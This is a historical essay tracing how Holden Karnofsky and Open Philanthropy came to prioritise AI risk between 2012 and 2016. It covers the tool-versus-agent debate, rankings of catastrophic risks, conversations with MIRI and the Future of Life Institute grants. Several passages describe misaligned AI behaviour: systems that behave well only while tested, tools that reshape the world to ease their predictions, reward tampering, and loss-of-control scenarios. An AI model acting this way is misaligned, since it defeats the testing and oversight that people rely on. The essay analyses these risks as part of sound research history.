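Karnofsky's criticisms of the organization held up best, since its own director accepted most of them, but they also became outdated fastest. By 2016 he thought the Institute, since renamed MIRI, had improved its operations and addressed some of his complaints, particularly about its lack of focus.

Karnofsky's first objection still holds as a warning against relying on a theory that nobody can test. Yudkowsky challenged the 90 percent figure, but he had no way to test a finished design safely, and he agreed that most goals that look right at first would be fatal. AI companies have since worked much more in the way Karnofsky recommended, by building systems, testing them and correcting what goes wrong. This approach doesn't solve the problem if a system behaves well only while people are testing it.

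The third objection was partly right. Useful AI systems did arrive gradually, and their developers trained them on large amounts of data instead of writing down a utility function and proving it safe. But Karnofsky was wrong to be so confident that the difference between capable and friendly AI would stop mattering. In 2026, AI companies still have only imperfect ways of making very capable systems pursue the intended goals.

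### Tools and agents since 2012

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) listed AI risk first. The longer document that Open Philanthropy published with it explains why he changed his mind about the tool argument. He had always known that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might be unable to see how an AI reached its answers, but he had thought both unlikely. Progress in *deep learning*, which trains large networks of simple units on data, and in *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, made both seem more likely to him.

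Reinforcement learning trains a system to act, so it might produce a good agent much faster than a good tool. Both methods also make it very hard to find out why a system does what it does, and a tool whose reasoning nobody can follow loses much of its advantage. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that trial and error could work for chess but that he found it hard to imagine it producing AGI. He didn't abandon tools entirely in 2016, but he saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible. He had also noticed that AI researchers weren't using the argument, so it probably didn't explain why they had ignored the Institute. (He had other reasons for changing his view of AI risk as well.)

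Others thought tools would be unstable even if people could build them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which credits Karnofsky with introducing the idea, lists several problems with systems that only answer questions. One is that a system can make its questions easier to answer by changing the world, for example by simplifying whatever it has to predict.

For a while, Karnofsky's view seemed more accurate than his critics'. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant called the AI systems of the time "extremely non-agentic" and was surprised that they could do so much without agency. That participant thought Karnofsky had predicted the situation well with his narrow claim that AI need not be an agent. Another thought AI development was clearly heading toward the kind of agents MIRI had worried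 about.

The second participant was right about the direction, since the leading AI systems of 2026 work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate a plan from its execution. A language model can generate a command, and the software around it can either show the command to a user or run it. But this also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, as Tallinn had said in 2011. Many modern agents use a loop like the one he described, in which a program prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, sends back the result and repeats the process.

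Karnofsky expected people to be more cautious about connecting the two steps than they were, and he gave too little weight to how useful agents would be. Muehlhauser had warned in his reply that even if the first six teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent. Karnofsky also assumed that anyone who released a powerful agent would be too reckless to use research on making it safe, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now sell agents and do that research themselves.

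## Comparing global catastrophic risks, 2013 to 2015

From 2013 to 2015, staff carried out the investigation of global catastrophic risks that Karnofsky had announced in 2012. They compared AI with pandemics, nuclear war and several other dangers. AI came third in their first published ranking. In the second, it tied with three other causes for second place, behind *biosecurity*, the work of preventing and preparing for pandemics and biological attacks.

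### Why these risks form a category

Asteroid strikes and engineered viruses pose similar problems for a funder, though they have little in common scientifically. Alexander Berger explained why in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, a June 2014 post for GiveWell. Governments and insurers tend to neglect disasters that seem very unlikely. Much of the benefit of preventing one goes to future generations, who can't hold today's institutions accountable. The rest is spread across everyone alive, so no particular group has a strong reason to lobby for prevention. Foundations can wait decades for results, yet few had shown any interest in these risks.

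Progress on such risks is also difficult. People have little experience with them and may need to get the response right the first time. A funder would also struggle to know whether its money had made a difference. Berger tentatively concluded that the high stakes and the lack of attention outweighed these difficulties.

GiveWell believed that economic development generally improves the world in ways nobody plans. Its *Possible global catastrophic risks* described a worldwide disaster as the most worrying counterpoint to that view, which gave GiveWell another reason to care about these risks.

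Staff found no reliable estimate of the total risk. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) calls the research behind it "rather cursory" because it consisted mainly of conversations with Carl Shulman and Seth Baum. The largest groups studying such risks in general were MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research center at Oxford. Each had an annual budget of about $1.1 million.

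### The individual investigations

Most of the individual investigations were also brief. Staff spoke with four people for Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*, five for its *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) and only one for its *Geomagnetic Storms*. They did more work for GiveWell's *Nuclear weapons policy* (2015), and according to Coefficient Giving, they tried to interview a representative set of experts on geoengineering. Open Philanthropy (2013) covered climate change. The table summarizes their findings. Its figures for climate philanthropy, geoengineering, asteroids and volcanoes come from Berger's post.

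| Risk | Main finding | Existing spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics and biological attacks | Natural flu pandemics were probably the largest current threat, but engineered pathogens could become a larger one. | About $5.6 billion from the US government in 2012; about $1.5 million from the one foundation with a dedicated program in 2011 |
| Nuclear war | War was unlikely but would be catastrophic. The main gaps were policy work outside the US and advocacy within it. | About $30 million a year from foundations; far more from governments |
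| Extreme climate change | Severe harm was likely over the next century. | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year from US philanthropy |
| Geoengineering (artificially cooling the planet) | It might be a cheap emergency measure, but one country could attempt it alone and cause a conflict. | About $10 million a year worldwide, mostly from governments |
| Geomagnetic storms (disturbances caused by eruptions on the sun) | A severe storm might shut down power grids across a continent for months, but experts disagreed about the damage. | Very little philanthropy |
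| Atomically precise manufacturing (building objects from molecules with atomic precision) | Scientists disagreed about whether it was possible. Cheap new weapons were a bigger worry than self-replicating machines. | About $0.8 million in 2013 revenue for the largest nonprofit listed |
| Advanced AI | People might lose control of a powerful system or deliberately misuse one. | About $1 million a year each for MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute; a $10 million donation from Elon Musk in 2015 |
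| Asteroids | NASA had already tracked 93 percent of those large enough to cause a possible global catastrophe. | Attention from NASA and a private foundation |
| Large volcanic eruptions | The chance of one that caused major crop failures was below 1 percent per century, and nobody could prevent it. | At most a few million dollars a year from philanthropy |

Berger concluded that human technology was more dangerous than nature. If our species had faced a 10 percent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving for 300,000 years would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than 10 percent per 10,000 years. This argument is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to make it if humanity had died out. It also doesn't apply to nuclear weapons or biotechnology, which have existed only for decades.

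Asteroids are the only risk in the table for which staff had good statistics. An impact big enough that it could cause a global catastrophe happens about once every 700,000 years, so the chance per century is about 1 in 7,000. Since NASA had tracked 93 percent of these asteroids and found none on course to hit Earth in the next few centuries, the remaining risk was about 1 in 100,000.

For other risks, staff had to decide whom to believe. They interviewed only one person about geomagnetic storms, the consultant John Kappenman, who warned that the kind of storm expected every 100 to 200 years could cause a worldwide blackout lasting years. An industry group expected only older transformers to fail, and the US Department of Homeland Security noted that Kappenman was the only source of the more extreme estimates. Staff guessed that he was overstating the risk and commissioned a longer study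 from another consultant, David Roodman. Open Philanthropy's *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”* recounts Roodman's conclusion that the best-known studies had exaggerated the danger but that it still deserved more attention.

Staff were similarly skeptical of a claim that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could threaten a billion people with starvation. One of the underlying studies predicted a 10 percent fall in average calorie intake in China. But China had food reserves that would last about two years, and people could eat crops that normally feed livestock.

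### The June 2014 ranking

Berger named three leading contenders, in the order he would have chosen them: biosecurity, geoengineering and AI. He thought each might have at least a 1 percent chance of causing extreme harm within 50 to 100 years, though he stressed how hard this was to quantify. All three received very little philanthropic money.

He was least sure about AI, on which the staff disagreed. Most academic AI researchers seemed not to consider powerful autonomous systems a substantial risk. Berger was inclined to defer to them, but he had never seen credible researchers publish a rigorous defense of this view. He thought it might be worth paying for one, even if it showed they were right not to worry. If Open Philanthropy took up AI, he expected it to spend less there than on the other two causes.

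Karnofsky added in a note that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He wanted to know whether the lack of preparation reflected "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or whether people were failing to act even though action might help. He guessed the latter, and hoped to make AI a priority if he was right. Before 2011, he had taken the silence of experts as a sign that they had strong counterarguments, but now he was investigating whether they had any.

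Karnofsky also wrote that the stakes justified work on AI even if it had a relatively low probability of making a difference. This sounds like the reasoning he had criticized in 2011. But he also pointed to the lack of a well-funded, full-time group studying how to prepare for advanced AI with substantial input from mainstream computer scientists.

In the comments on GiveWell's blog, Nick Beckstead questioned Berger's summary of expert opinion. The Future of Humanity Institute had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and 29 had answered. Their median estimates were a 5 percent chance that AI would go from human level to superintelligence within two years, and a 10 percent chance that superintelligent AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives 0.5 percent, which is 500 times the remaining asteroid risk. This figure assumes that someone builds human-level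 AI, and it is based on a few researchers' guesses, which are much weaker evidence than a count of asteroids.

Berger didn't trust a survey that 71 percent of the researchers contacted had not answered. The main professional association for AI had convened a panel that considered radical outcomes unlikely, and he gave its view more weight. He also suspected that people rarely give odds as long as 1,000 to 1, even for things they consider very unlikely. Still, he accepted that a sizable share of the field might put the risk between 0.1 and 0.5 percent, and that a risk of that size would be worth worrying about. With about 7 billion people alive, even a 0.1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 7 million expected deaths.

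### Why biosecurity came first in 2015

By March 2015, staff wanted to stop investigating and start spending. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* set a goal of being in the late stages of a "big bet" within six months, meaning either a grant of at least $5 million or a full-time hire. GiveWell also published its priorities, with 1 as the highest. Some of them were:

| Cause | Priority | Overall risk | Goal |
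|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | High | Hire a specialist |
| AI | 2 | High | Monitor the field |
| Geoengineering | 2 | Medium-high | Make grants to build up the field |
| Geomagnetic storms | 2 | Medium-low | Find out whether the power grid needs more research |
| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Medium-high | Watch for outstanding opportunities |
| Climate change, apart from geoengineering | 4 | Medium-high | None |
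| Asteroids | 5 | Low | None |

AI and biosecurity got the same risk rating. GiveWell considered biosecurity the most threatening risk on the list "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence", so the difference in priority came from what a funder could do about each.

In biosecurity, philanthropists could try to influence billions of dollars in government spending. Better preparation for natural pandemics might also help against engineered ones, so people could check some of the work's benefits within a few years. The field involved local, national and international bodies and was complicated enough to keep a specialist busy. Staff were also fairly convinced there were good projects to fund.

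They were much less sure of this for AI. Few people worked on it, and Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants, more than four times the combined annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. A new donor might therefore find little to fund for a while. Donors could try to build up the field, but GiveWell was unsure whether that would be wise even in geoengineering, where it had done more research.

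### The published overview of AI risk

Staff had begun looking into AI by early 2014. Between February and April they interviewed three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich, but they paused the work when they learned that the Future of Life Institute was planning a conference on the subject. They published their findings in August 2015, five months after the ranking, in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*.

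The overview describes two main dangers. The first is losing control of a very capable system. In an example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. The AI may understand what people want, but it pursues the goal its designers gave it, which left out nearly everything people care about.

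The second danger is that governments or other groups use AI for surveillance, cyberattacks or military planning. If one country expected a rival to gain a large advantage this way, even nuclear deterrence might become unstable. Dario Amodei, by then a scientific advisor to Open Philanthropy, suggested this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not focused on it.

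Staff listed several reasons why people might never lose control. Narrower AI systems, such as one that only reads scientific papers and proposes experiments, might change the world first. Tools might come before agents, as Karnofsky had argued in 2012. A badly designed system might tamper with its own reward instead of seizing resources. Progress might also be slow, as in chess, where programs took decades to go from matching very strong players to surpassing all humans.

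Staff also looked for good arguments against preparing but found most of those they read unconvincing. Many critics discussed machines with negative emotions, which has little to do with the paperclip example.

Staff's reasoning was weaker on an open letter in which many prominent researchers called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". They found the letter worrying whatever the signers had meant by it. If the signers wanted research on loss of control, staff saw this as a reason to take the problem more seriously. If the signers hadn't thought about it, staff worried that the people best placed to examine the problem were neglecting it. A strong case against preparing could still have changed staff's minds.

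A funder could pay for technical research, policy research or the training of new researchers. Amodei and another advisor, Jacob Steinhardt, recommended work on systems that learn people's values, recognize when they are likely to be wrong, keep working in unfamiliar conditions, and make decisions that people can understand. GiveWell thought it was too early to advocate regulation.

The main objection to funding work on AI risk was that the largest risks were probably still at least a couple of decades away. Other people might do the important work later, when they understood the problem better, and make the early research redundant. Staff replied that advanced AI might arrive sooner and that building a mature research field could take many years. For atomically precise manufacturing, by contrast, the experts they interviewed thought close observers would almost certainly see dangerous capabilities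 coming, unless someone developed them in secret.

### Do only extinction risks matter in the long run?

Some people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute thought that a funder who cares most about the distant future should concentrate almost entirely on extinction, because they expected humanity to recover eventually from any lesser catastrophe. In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Beckstead (2015) defended Open Philanthropy's broader approach without disputing that the distant future matters most.

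He distinguished *level 1* events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from *level 2* events, which kill everyone. For almost every risk, level 1 events are much more likely. If there is some chance that civilization never fully recovers from such an event, level 1 events could threaten the long-term future about as much as extinction events do. For example, suppose a level 1 pandemic has a 10 percent chance of happening this century and an extinction-level pandemic has a 0.1 percent chance. If civilization never fully recovered from 1 in 100 level 1 pandemics, the two would threaten the long-term future equally.

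Beckstead had two reasons to doubt that recovery was certain. Historians don't agree on what caused the scientific and social progress of the last few centuries, so nobody knows what would stop it. There is also almost no precedent for losing a large share of the world's population during a period of rapid progress. The world wars and the 1918 flu each killed less than about 5 percent, and the Black Death, which killed 17 to 45 percent, came before that period. He compared humanity to someone raising a sapling who has little experience with trees and can't be sure that it will grow normally after losing 40 percent of its branches.

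A disaster might also help, for example by prompting people to prepare for worse ones. Beckstead thought the harm would outweigh any such benefit, but he admitted that he had not fully explained why. He also gave no figure for the chance that civilization fails to recover, though his conclusion depends on it. If the chance in the example were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, extinction would be the larger threat by a factor of 100.

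He named AI as the most likely exception. Some people might survive a pandemic or a nuclear war in bunkers, but Luke Muehlhauser had argued that a superintelligent machine could seek out the survivors. With AI, extinction might therefore be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe. Beckstead's argument thus supports biosecurity more than it supports AI. Funders who reject it and count only extinction have less reason to worry about most pandemics and would probably rank AI higher.

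### How much depended on judgment

GiveWell had enough evidence to put asteroids near the bottom of its list of risks, but it ordered the risks near the top mostly by judgment. It described the chance of its worst AI scenario as "highly uncertain but plausible" and that of an engineered pandemic as "highly uncertain but quite plausible". It called some other scenarios "somewhat conjunctive". Karnofsky explained to a reader that such a scenario requires several specific events to happen together, which makes it less likely. He added that for the most uncertain risks, this kind of reasoning was most of what staff had to go on.

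GiveWell applied this label to its worst scenarios for geoengineering and geomagnetic storms but not to its worst AI scenario. Yet Karnofsky had objected in 2012 that the Singularity Institute's scenario required too many things to go a particular way, and the 2015 overview still listed several conditions for losing control of an AI. Staff may have had good reasons to treat AI differently, but they didn't publish them with the ranking.

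How neglected a cause looks also depends on how a funder defines it. Chris Corliss, a reader, pointed out that anyone who divides an issue finely enough will find some part that nobody funds. Geoengineering, for example, looks neglected on its own but not as part of climate change. Staff had a reason to count private money separately from public money, since a small foundation grant might influence a much larger government budget. But private funding can disappear quickly. The MacArthur Foundation, once the largest funder of nuclear security, later withdrew, which removed about a third of the field's funding.

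Outsiders could do little to check the ranking when it appeared, because GiveWell had prioritized investigating over writing and had not yet published its research on AI. Most of the people GiveWell could find who compared such risks had ties to effective altruism, as GiveWell did, so their agreement was not strong independent support.

GiveWell also never estimated how much a grant would reduce any of these risks. For AI, staff wrote that it was hard to know in advance whether research would help at all.

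## Why Holden Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk, 2013 to 2015

While Open Philanthropy's staff compared AI with pandemics and other dangers, Karnofsky was changing his mind about AI risk. He explained how in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published in September 2016. In 2012 he had thought that AI experts ignored the Singularity Institute because they had strong arguments against its views. By early 2015 he thought that hardly any of them had considered the question of AI risk.

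### What the silence of experts could mean

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that the more important a topic was, the more likely some community of qualified people was already studying it. For AI those people would be computer scientists, and hardly any of them endorsed the Institute's arguments. He guessed that they had good counterarguments but weren't bothering to publish them.

This conclusion depended mostly on the assumption. Researchers who have privately refuted an argument are just as quiet as researchers who have never heard it, so someone has to ask them. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that the field has a strong objection and that it has never engaged with the argument. You guess that a researcher would fail to give a concrete objection 20 percent of the time in the first case and 80 percent of the time in the second. If one researcher has no objection, the second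 explanation becomes 4 times as likely as the first. If three have none, it becomes 64 times as likely, provided the three are independent. If you only know about them through the same friend, the right figure may be close to 4.

Jaan Tallinn had offered the other explanation in May 2011. In the phone call that he and Karnofsky published, Tallinn said that AI developers "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". A year later, Karnofsky still preferred his own guess.

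### Conversations with AI researchers

Karnofsky's view began to shift after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people working on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the topics MIRI (the Institute's new name) worked on, or avoided them for fear of seeming unserious. These colleagues didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks.

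This evidence was informal and partly secondhand, and Karnofsky names none of the people involved. Experts may also have reasons they can't state. Karnofsky himself used to believe that experienced people have useful intuitions they can't put into words, and by that standard an AI researcher's lack of interest should count as some evidence. The fear of seeming unserious is stronger evidence, because it would keep researchers quiet whatever they privately thought.

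The formal interviews of early 2014 don't settle the matter either. Alexander Berger spoke with three professors, and Jacob Steinhardt joined two of the conversations. One professor was Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he was already on the advisory board of a center that studies existential risk, so he wasn't a typical researcher. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) reports that Dietterich thought the AI community was concerned about risks to society from advanced AI. That seems to contradict the idea that nobody had engaged, but the concern he described may not have been about losing control of AI. In his June 2014 post for GiveWell, Berger noted that many AI researchers thought accidents and AI-enabled crime were worth preparing for.

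The interviews were therefore compatible both with Berger's inclination to defer to the experts and with Karnofsky's guess that they were neglecting something.

### The recorded conversations with MIRI

Karnofsky met MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser on October 27, 2013. He brought Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. Karnofsky opened by saying that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often talked about how bad MIRI's strategy was.

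A summary published by MIRI (2014) lists a dozen or so disagreements. One concerned a scenario in which designers want an AI to make people happy, but it learns to maximize the number of smiling faces and fills the universe with them. Yudkowsky thought this illustrated a worrying class of failures, but Steinhardt and Amodei found the whole class implausible. They also thought that examining the internal state of an AI that only answers questions should not be too hard. Yudkowsky expected such a system to be very hard to build, and thought people often find a program's internal state opaque at first.

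The most relevant exchange was about why so few academics had good ideas on the subject. Yudkowsky complained that people invented theories of friendly AI without asking, as a computer security expert would, how they might fail. In the transcript, also published by MIRI (2014), Karnofsky answered that people probably weren't taking the subject seriously or giving it much thought. He believed academics could criticize their own ideas perfectly well but weren't in the habit of choosing problems by importance, so someone had to interest them in this one. He thought the problem was too big for MIRI's team and needed to become a field "like string theory".

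So Karnofsky was already attributing the state of the field to a lack of engagement months before the events he later called decisive, which supports his account of a gradual change. He had also been looking for technically trained people who had studied MIRI's arguments and disagreed with many of them, and at the meeting he found two, Steinhardt and Amodei. They objected to MIRI's picture of how AI would work and fail, but neither argued that safety research was pointless. Their views may not have been typical of the field, since they were only two people and both were already interested enough to spend a day on the subject.

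Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again on January 16, 2014. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) shows that they agreed on more than he had expected. He complained that many people read "Astronomical Waste" and concluded that existential risk was the best cause without checking whether others were already dealing with it. Yudkowsky agreed and suggested a joint statement. Karnofsky later cited this conversation as one reason he stopped associating MIRI's staff with Pascal's mugging. He found that they expected to argue for probabilities of at least 1 percent or 10 percent.

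Yudkowsky also asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he tried to do something about risks such as bioterrorism and AI. "Less than Good Ventures has," he replied, and added that "we're probably going to do something". They still didn't see eye to eye on AI itself, he said. The conversation taught him what MIRI's leaders believed, but it couldn't tell him whether outside experts had a good answer to them. (The discussion continued by email, and Muehlhauser (2014), in *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky about Future-Oriented Philanthropy*, announced an edited version that February.)

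### The reception of *Superintelligence*

Karnofsky changed his mind most after Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He had skimmed the book before its release and thought it made much the same arguments as MIRI, though more clearly and carefully. He recalled in 2016 that he would have "strongly predicted" that AI researchers would ignore or pan it.

Instead, the book got a lot of favorable attention, including from public figures. Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms compelling. He had thought his own distinction between tools and agents might explain why AI researchers were silent about the risk, but none of the researchers he read used it. Friends in the field also told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

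The last observation is the most useful, because researchers can't have quietly refuted an argument they have never heard. But it too came through friends, and the rest is weaker than it looks. Praise from public figures is little evidence of what experts think. Russell's agreement wasn't news, because Berger had already named him in June 2014 as someone who wanted action. Karnofsky reconstructed the failed prediction two years later, and it doesn't fit well with what he said in October 2013. According to MIRI's summary, he and Amodei thought then that it was relatively easy to rally people behind safety issues, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Karnofsky may have meant that researchers would listen to the right messenger and that Bostrom wasn't one.

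If the arguments stayed nearly the same and only their reception changed, then the reception depended on something else, such as Bostrom's clearer writing or his position at Oxford. That is a good reason not to treat either silence or praise as evidence of whether an argument is sound.

Open Philanthropy looked for serious critics. In its August 2015 overview, GiveWell pointed readers to an online discussion of the book that it considered representative of the opposing arguments, and invited them to judge for themselves. For more detail, it recommended Muehlhauser's collection of objections and replies, much of which staff agreed with. Muehlhauser was by then a GiveWell research analyst, though he hadn't written the collection for that job. He had also recently run MIRI, so he wasn't a neutral guide to its critics.

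### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer group led by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in Puerto Rico on January 2–5, 2015. The conference brought together top AI researchers, according to the institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). Steinhardt and Howie Lempel, who worked on global catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy, attended on its behalf. Karnofsky relied partly on reports from the conference.

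In March, GiveWell called the conference "a major update." It took the open letter that followed to mean that a wide variety of qualified people saw real risks and thought useful research could begin. Karnofsky acknowledged that the letter was too broad to be a clear endorsement of *Superintelligence*, but he thought that what he had learned by then had "falsified" his guess that strong hidden counterarguments existed.

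This was probably the best of the four tests, because a meeting about the future of AI was an obvious place for leading researchers to raise a decisive objection if they knew of one. But "falsified" is too strong, since people who think a subject is silly are less likely to attend a conference on it, and someone can favor more reliable software without believing that AI might escape human control. Karnofsky could reasonably conclude that nobody he could find had a strong counterargument, and that many researchers had never looked for one.

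He went further in the 2016 Open Philanthropy document, concluding that no academic field could be considered the main source of expertise on these risks, because the risks mix technical and social questions and don't belong to any one branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. This seems true of 2015, but the people who spend years studying a danger are mostly those who took it seriously to begin with. Like the silence of everyone else, their agreement is therefore weak evidence for a funder looking for advice.

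### The first AI grant

After the conference, the Future of Life Institute used Elon Musk's $10 million gift to start a competition for research grants. It invited proposals on January 22 (Kumar 2016, *Grants Timeline*) and planned to award about $6 million of the gift. Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied, asking for about $100 million, about 17 times the amount available.

Open Philanthropy followed the process closely because the Institute was offering the first grants meant explicitly for mainstream academic work on AI safety. Lempel and Amodei read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave some promising ones unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the Institute to expect at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the expert panel's final meeting in late June, and Open Philanthropy settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel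 considered among the strongest.

The 37 winning projects included several on how AI systems could learn what people value, one by a MIRI researcher on aligning superintelligent systems, and others on autonomous weapons and the economic effects of AI. Staff liked this variety because they thought it was too early to know which research would matter.

They also wanted academics to feel that applying had been worth their time, since a strong applicant who got nothing might never try the subject again. Another reason for the grant was that Musk's money came at $2 million a year for three years, which made it hard for the Institute to spend all of it if any project lasted only one or two years. Open Philanthropy's money removed this problem.

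Staff had reservations about the process. The Institute was asking them for money while advising them on how to spend it, so it had a reason to make the applications sound good. Staff found significantly fewer very strong first-round proposals than the Institute's estimate had implied. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, possibly because the budgets were small, which may partly explain why the winners did little work on deep learning.

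Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that about 8 of the 37 projects had been below the cutoff before Open Philanthropy added its money, and that after a year 6 of those 8 seemed to be going fairly well. Amodei, who sat on the review panel, had argued for 11 first-round proposals, of which 10 advanced and 4 won grants. Lempel thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had been worth the money but was less sure that it had been worth his time.

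The many applications seem to confirm that academics would work on AI safety once somebody took it seriously and offered to pay, though academics also apply for money to support what they already do. By 2017, staff had become more worried about researchers simply relabeling their existing work as AI safety.

### Had AI risk stopped being neglected?

Karnofsky had told MIRI in 2014 that a cause is good partly because others neglect it. A year later, he worried that AI risk was no longer neglected. The book, the letter and Musk's gift had persuaded him that the problem was real, and they might have persuaded others too. If so, the cause might have stopped being promising "just as I saw the case for it". In March 2015, staff said they didn't know how crowded the field was and decided to watch what the Future of Life Institute funded and what gaps remained.

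Even with Musk's money, staff saw more good proposals in the grant competition than the Institute could fund. His gift was large only for a tiny field, and spending on this first round of projects would come to about $2 million a year. But staff thought some of the winners would have found money elsewhere, so the shortage was smaller than it looked from the number of applications.

Later in 2015 Open Philanthropy hired Daniel Dewey as a contractor to survey the field. Karnofsky also came to expect transformative AI sooner than he had before. Both made the cause more attractive to him, and in 2016 he argued that it was an outstanding opportunity.

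### Trusting effective altruists and doing without quick feedback

Karnofsky's views on AI changed along with two broader beliefs. The first was about the effective altruism community, especially the people he had met through Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong. He had thought they accepted startling conclusions after too little investigation, but by 2016 he considered their community the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a "peer group".

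One reason was that Open Philanthropy had chosen causes by its own criteria and ended up with several of the community's favorites, including AI, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. Karnofsky took this as a sign that the community's enthusiasm predicted what he would find promising. But Open Philanthropy's choices weren't independent of the community's views, since GiveWell had consulted people from the community about global catastrophic risks.

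He had also come to put less weight on conventional success when judging whose opinions to trust. He had expected further investigation to bring him closer to the opinions of very accomplished people, but it moved him further away. He decided that such people were often too busy to think about unusual questions, or had trained themselves to think well only about their own work. A successful machine learning researcher, for example, might not have had the time or inclination to think about the long-term risks of AI.

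The second belief, which Karnofsky held when he started GiveWell, was that projects needed feedback to do much good. In January 2014 he still told Yudkowsky that the track record of "visualizing where it's all going is really bad", while people who simply did good things had a very good one. By 2016 he thought long-term predictions had been somewhat accurate, though far from mostly right.

Karnofsky had been reading history, mostly outside work. Bell Labs and Xerox PARC, two corporate research centers, had produced great value through risky long-term investments, with little competition or accountability. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had used simple logic to reach conclusions that many people found repugnant, such as that slavery should be abolished and homosexual acts decriminalized. Karnofsky thought a remarkable number of Bentham's conclusions had turned out well. He also found fewer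 famous scientists who were badly wrong outside their own fields than he had expected.

An obvious weakness of these examples is that history books are mostly about people who turned out to be important. Karnofsky had considered this, and replied that a few large foundations had produced many of philanthropy's successes and that many scientists had made several major contributions, which would be unlikely if they had just been lucky. This helps a little, but he kept no good records of what he read and never counted the failures. He showed that important work is possible without quick feedback, but not how often it succeeds, which matters more to a funder.

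He kept part of his old view. He still thought that effective altruists underrated feedback and that people with little time to investigate could reasonably prefer GiveWell's top charities.

Karnofsky wrote that his three changes of mind had helped cause each other. Trusting the community made him more willing to believe its arguments about AI, and its early interest in AI became one of his main reasons for trusting it. Each step is reasonable on its own, but someone who takes both can easily count the same evidence twice.

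### Did his friends matter more than the evidence?

Karnofsky expected readers to ask whether new friends had changed his mind. He thought his social circle was a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining Open Philanthropy. Beckstead introduced him to other people's views. His other housemates sympathized with effective altruism but weren't closely involved in it. He said he had little social contact with the rest of the community, though he dealt with many of its members at work.

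One could argue that Karnofsky's friends and colleagues played a much larger part. His views began to change when he moved to a city full of people who worked on AI, and much of his evidence came through people he knew. Friends told him what their colleagues thought, and an employee and an advisor reported on the conference. He then judged the critics of *Superintelligence* himself and found their arguments weak. Berger, who did the interviews, was more skeptical in June 2014. Prestige may have mattered too. In 2016 Karnofsky considered whether he had held his old views partly to avoid being associated with low-status people, and said it didn't feel that way. He didn't consider whether AI risk became easier to accept once Musk and well-known scientists took it up.

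The timing also counts against this explanation. Karnofsky had known and liked members of the community since 2007, yet he resisted their conclusions for six years. He spent much of the October 2013 meeting arguing with MIRI. In June 2014, before the conference, he published both explanations for the field's inactivity and said which one he favored, so he did not invent the test after he knew the result.

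The evidence seems good enough to explain why Karnofsky changed his mind about whether experts had a strong unstated objection. His housemates had no influence over how AI researchers around the world responded to a book. Friends and colleagues probably had more influence on his opinion of effective altruists, which he formed largely by getting to know them. He couldn't have measured this influence by introspection, and he admitted that he had no good way to assess how mistaken he had been.

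The public assessment Berger considered funding in June 2014 would have tested his conclusion better, especially if a skeptic without ties to the community had written it.

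## The 2016 forecast of at least a ten percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years

By 2016 Karnofsky no longer thought that AI researchers had a strong unstated argument against worrying about AI, but he also needed some idea of when AI might become powerful enough to matter. After about a year of looking into the question, he wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), published on 6 May, that there was at least a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, or by 2036. Without this belief, he wrote, AI risk would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

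### What "at least 10 percent" meant

Karnofsky made two claims about the same event:

- The probability was at least 10 percent, and this view was moderately robust. He was fairly, but not highly, confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also arrive at 10 percent or more.
- The probability was at least 1 percent, and this view was highly robust. He was highly confident that such an investigation would arrive at 1 percent or more.

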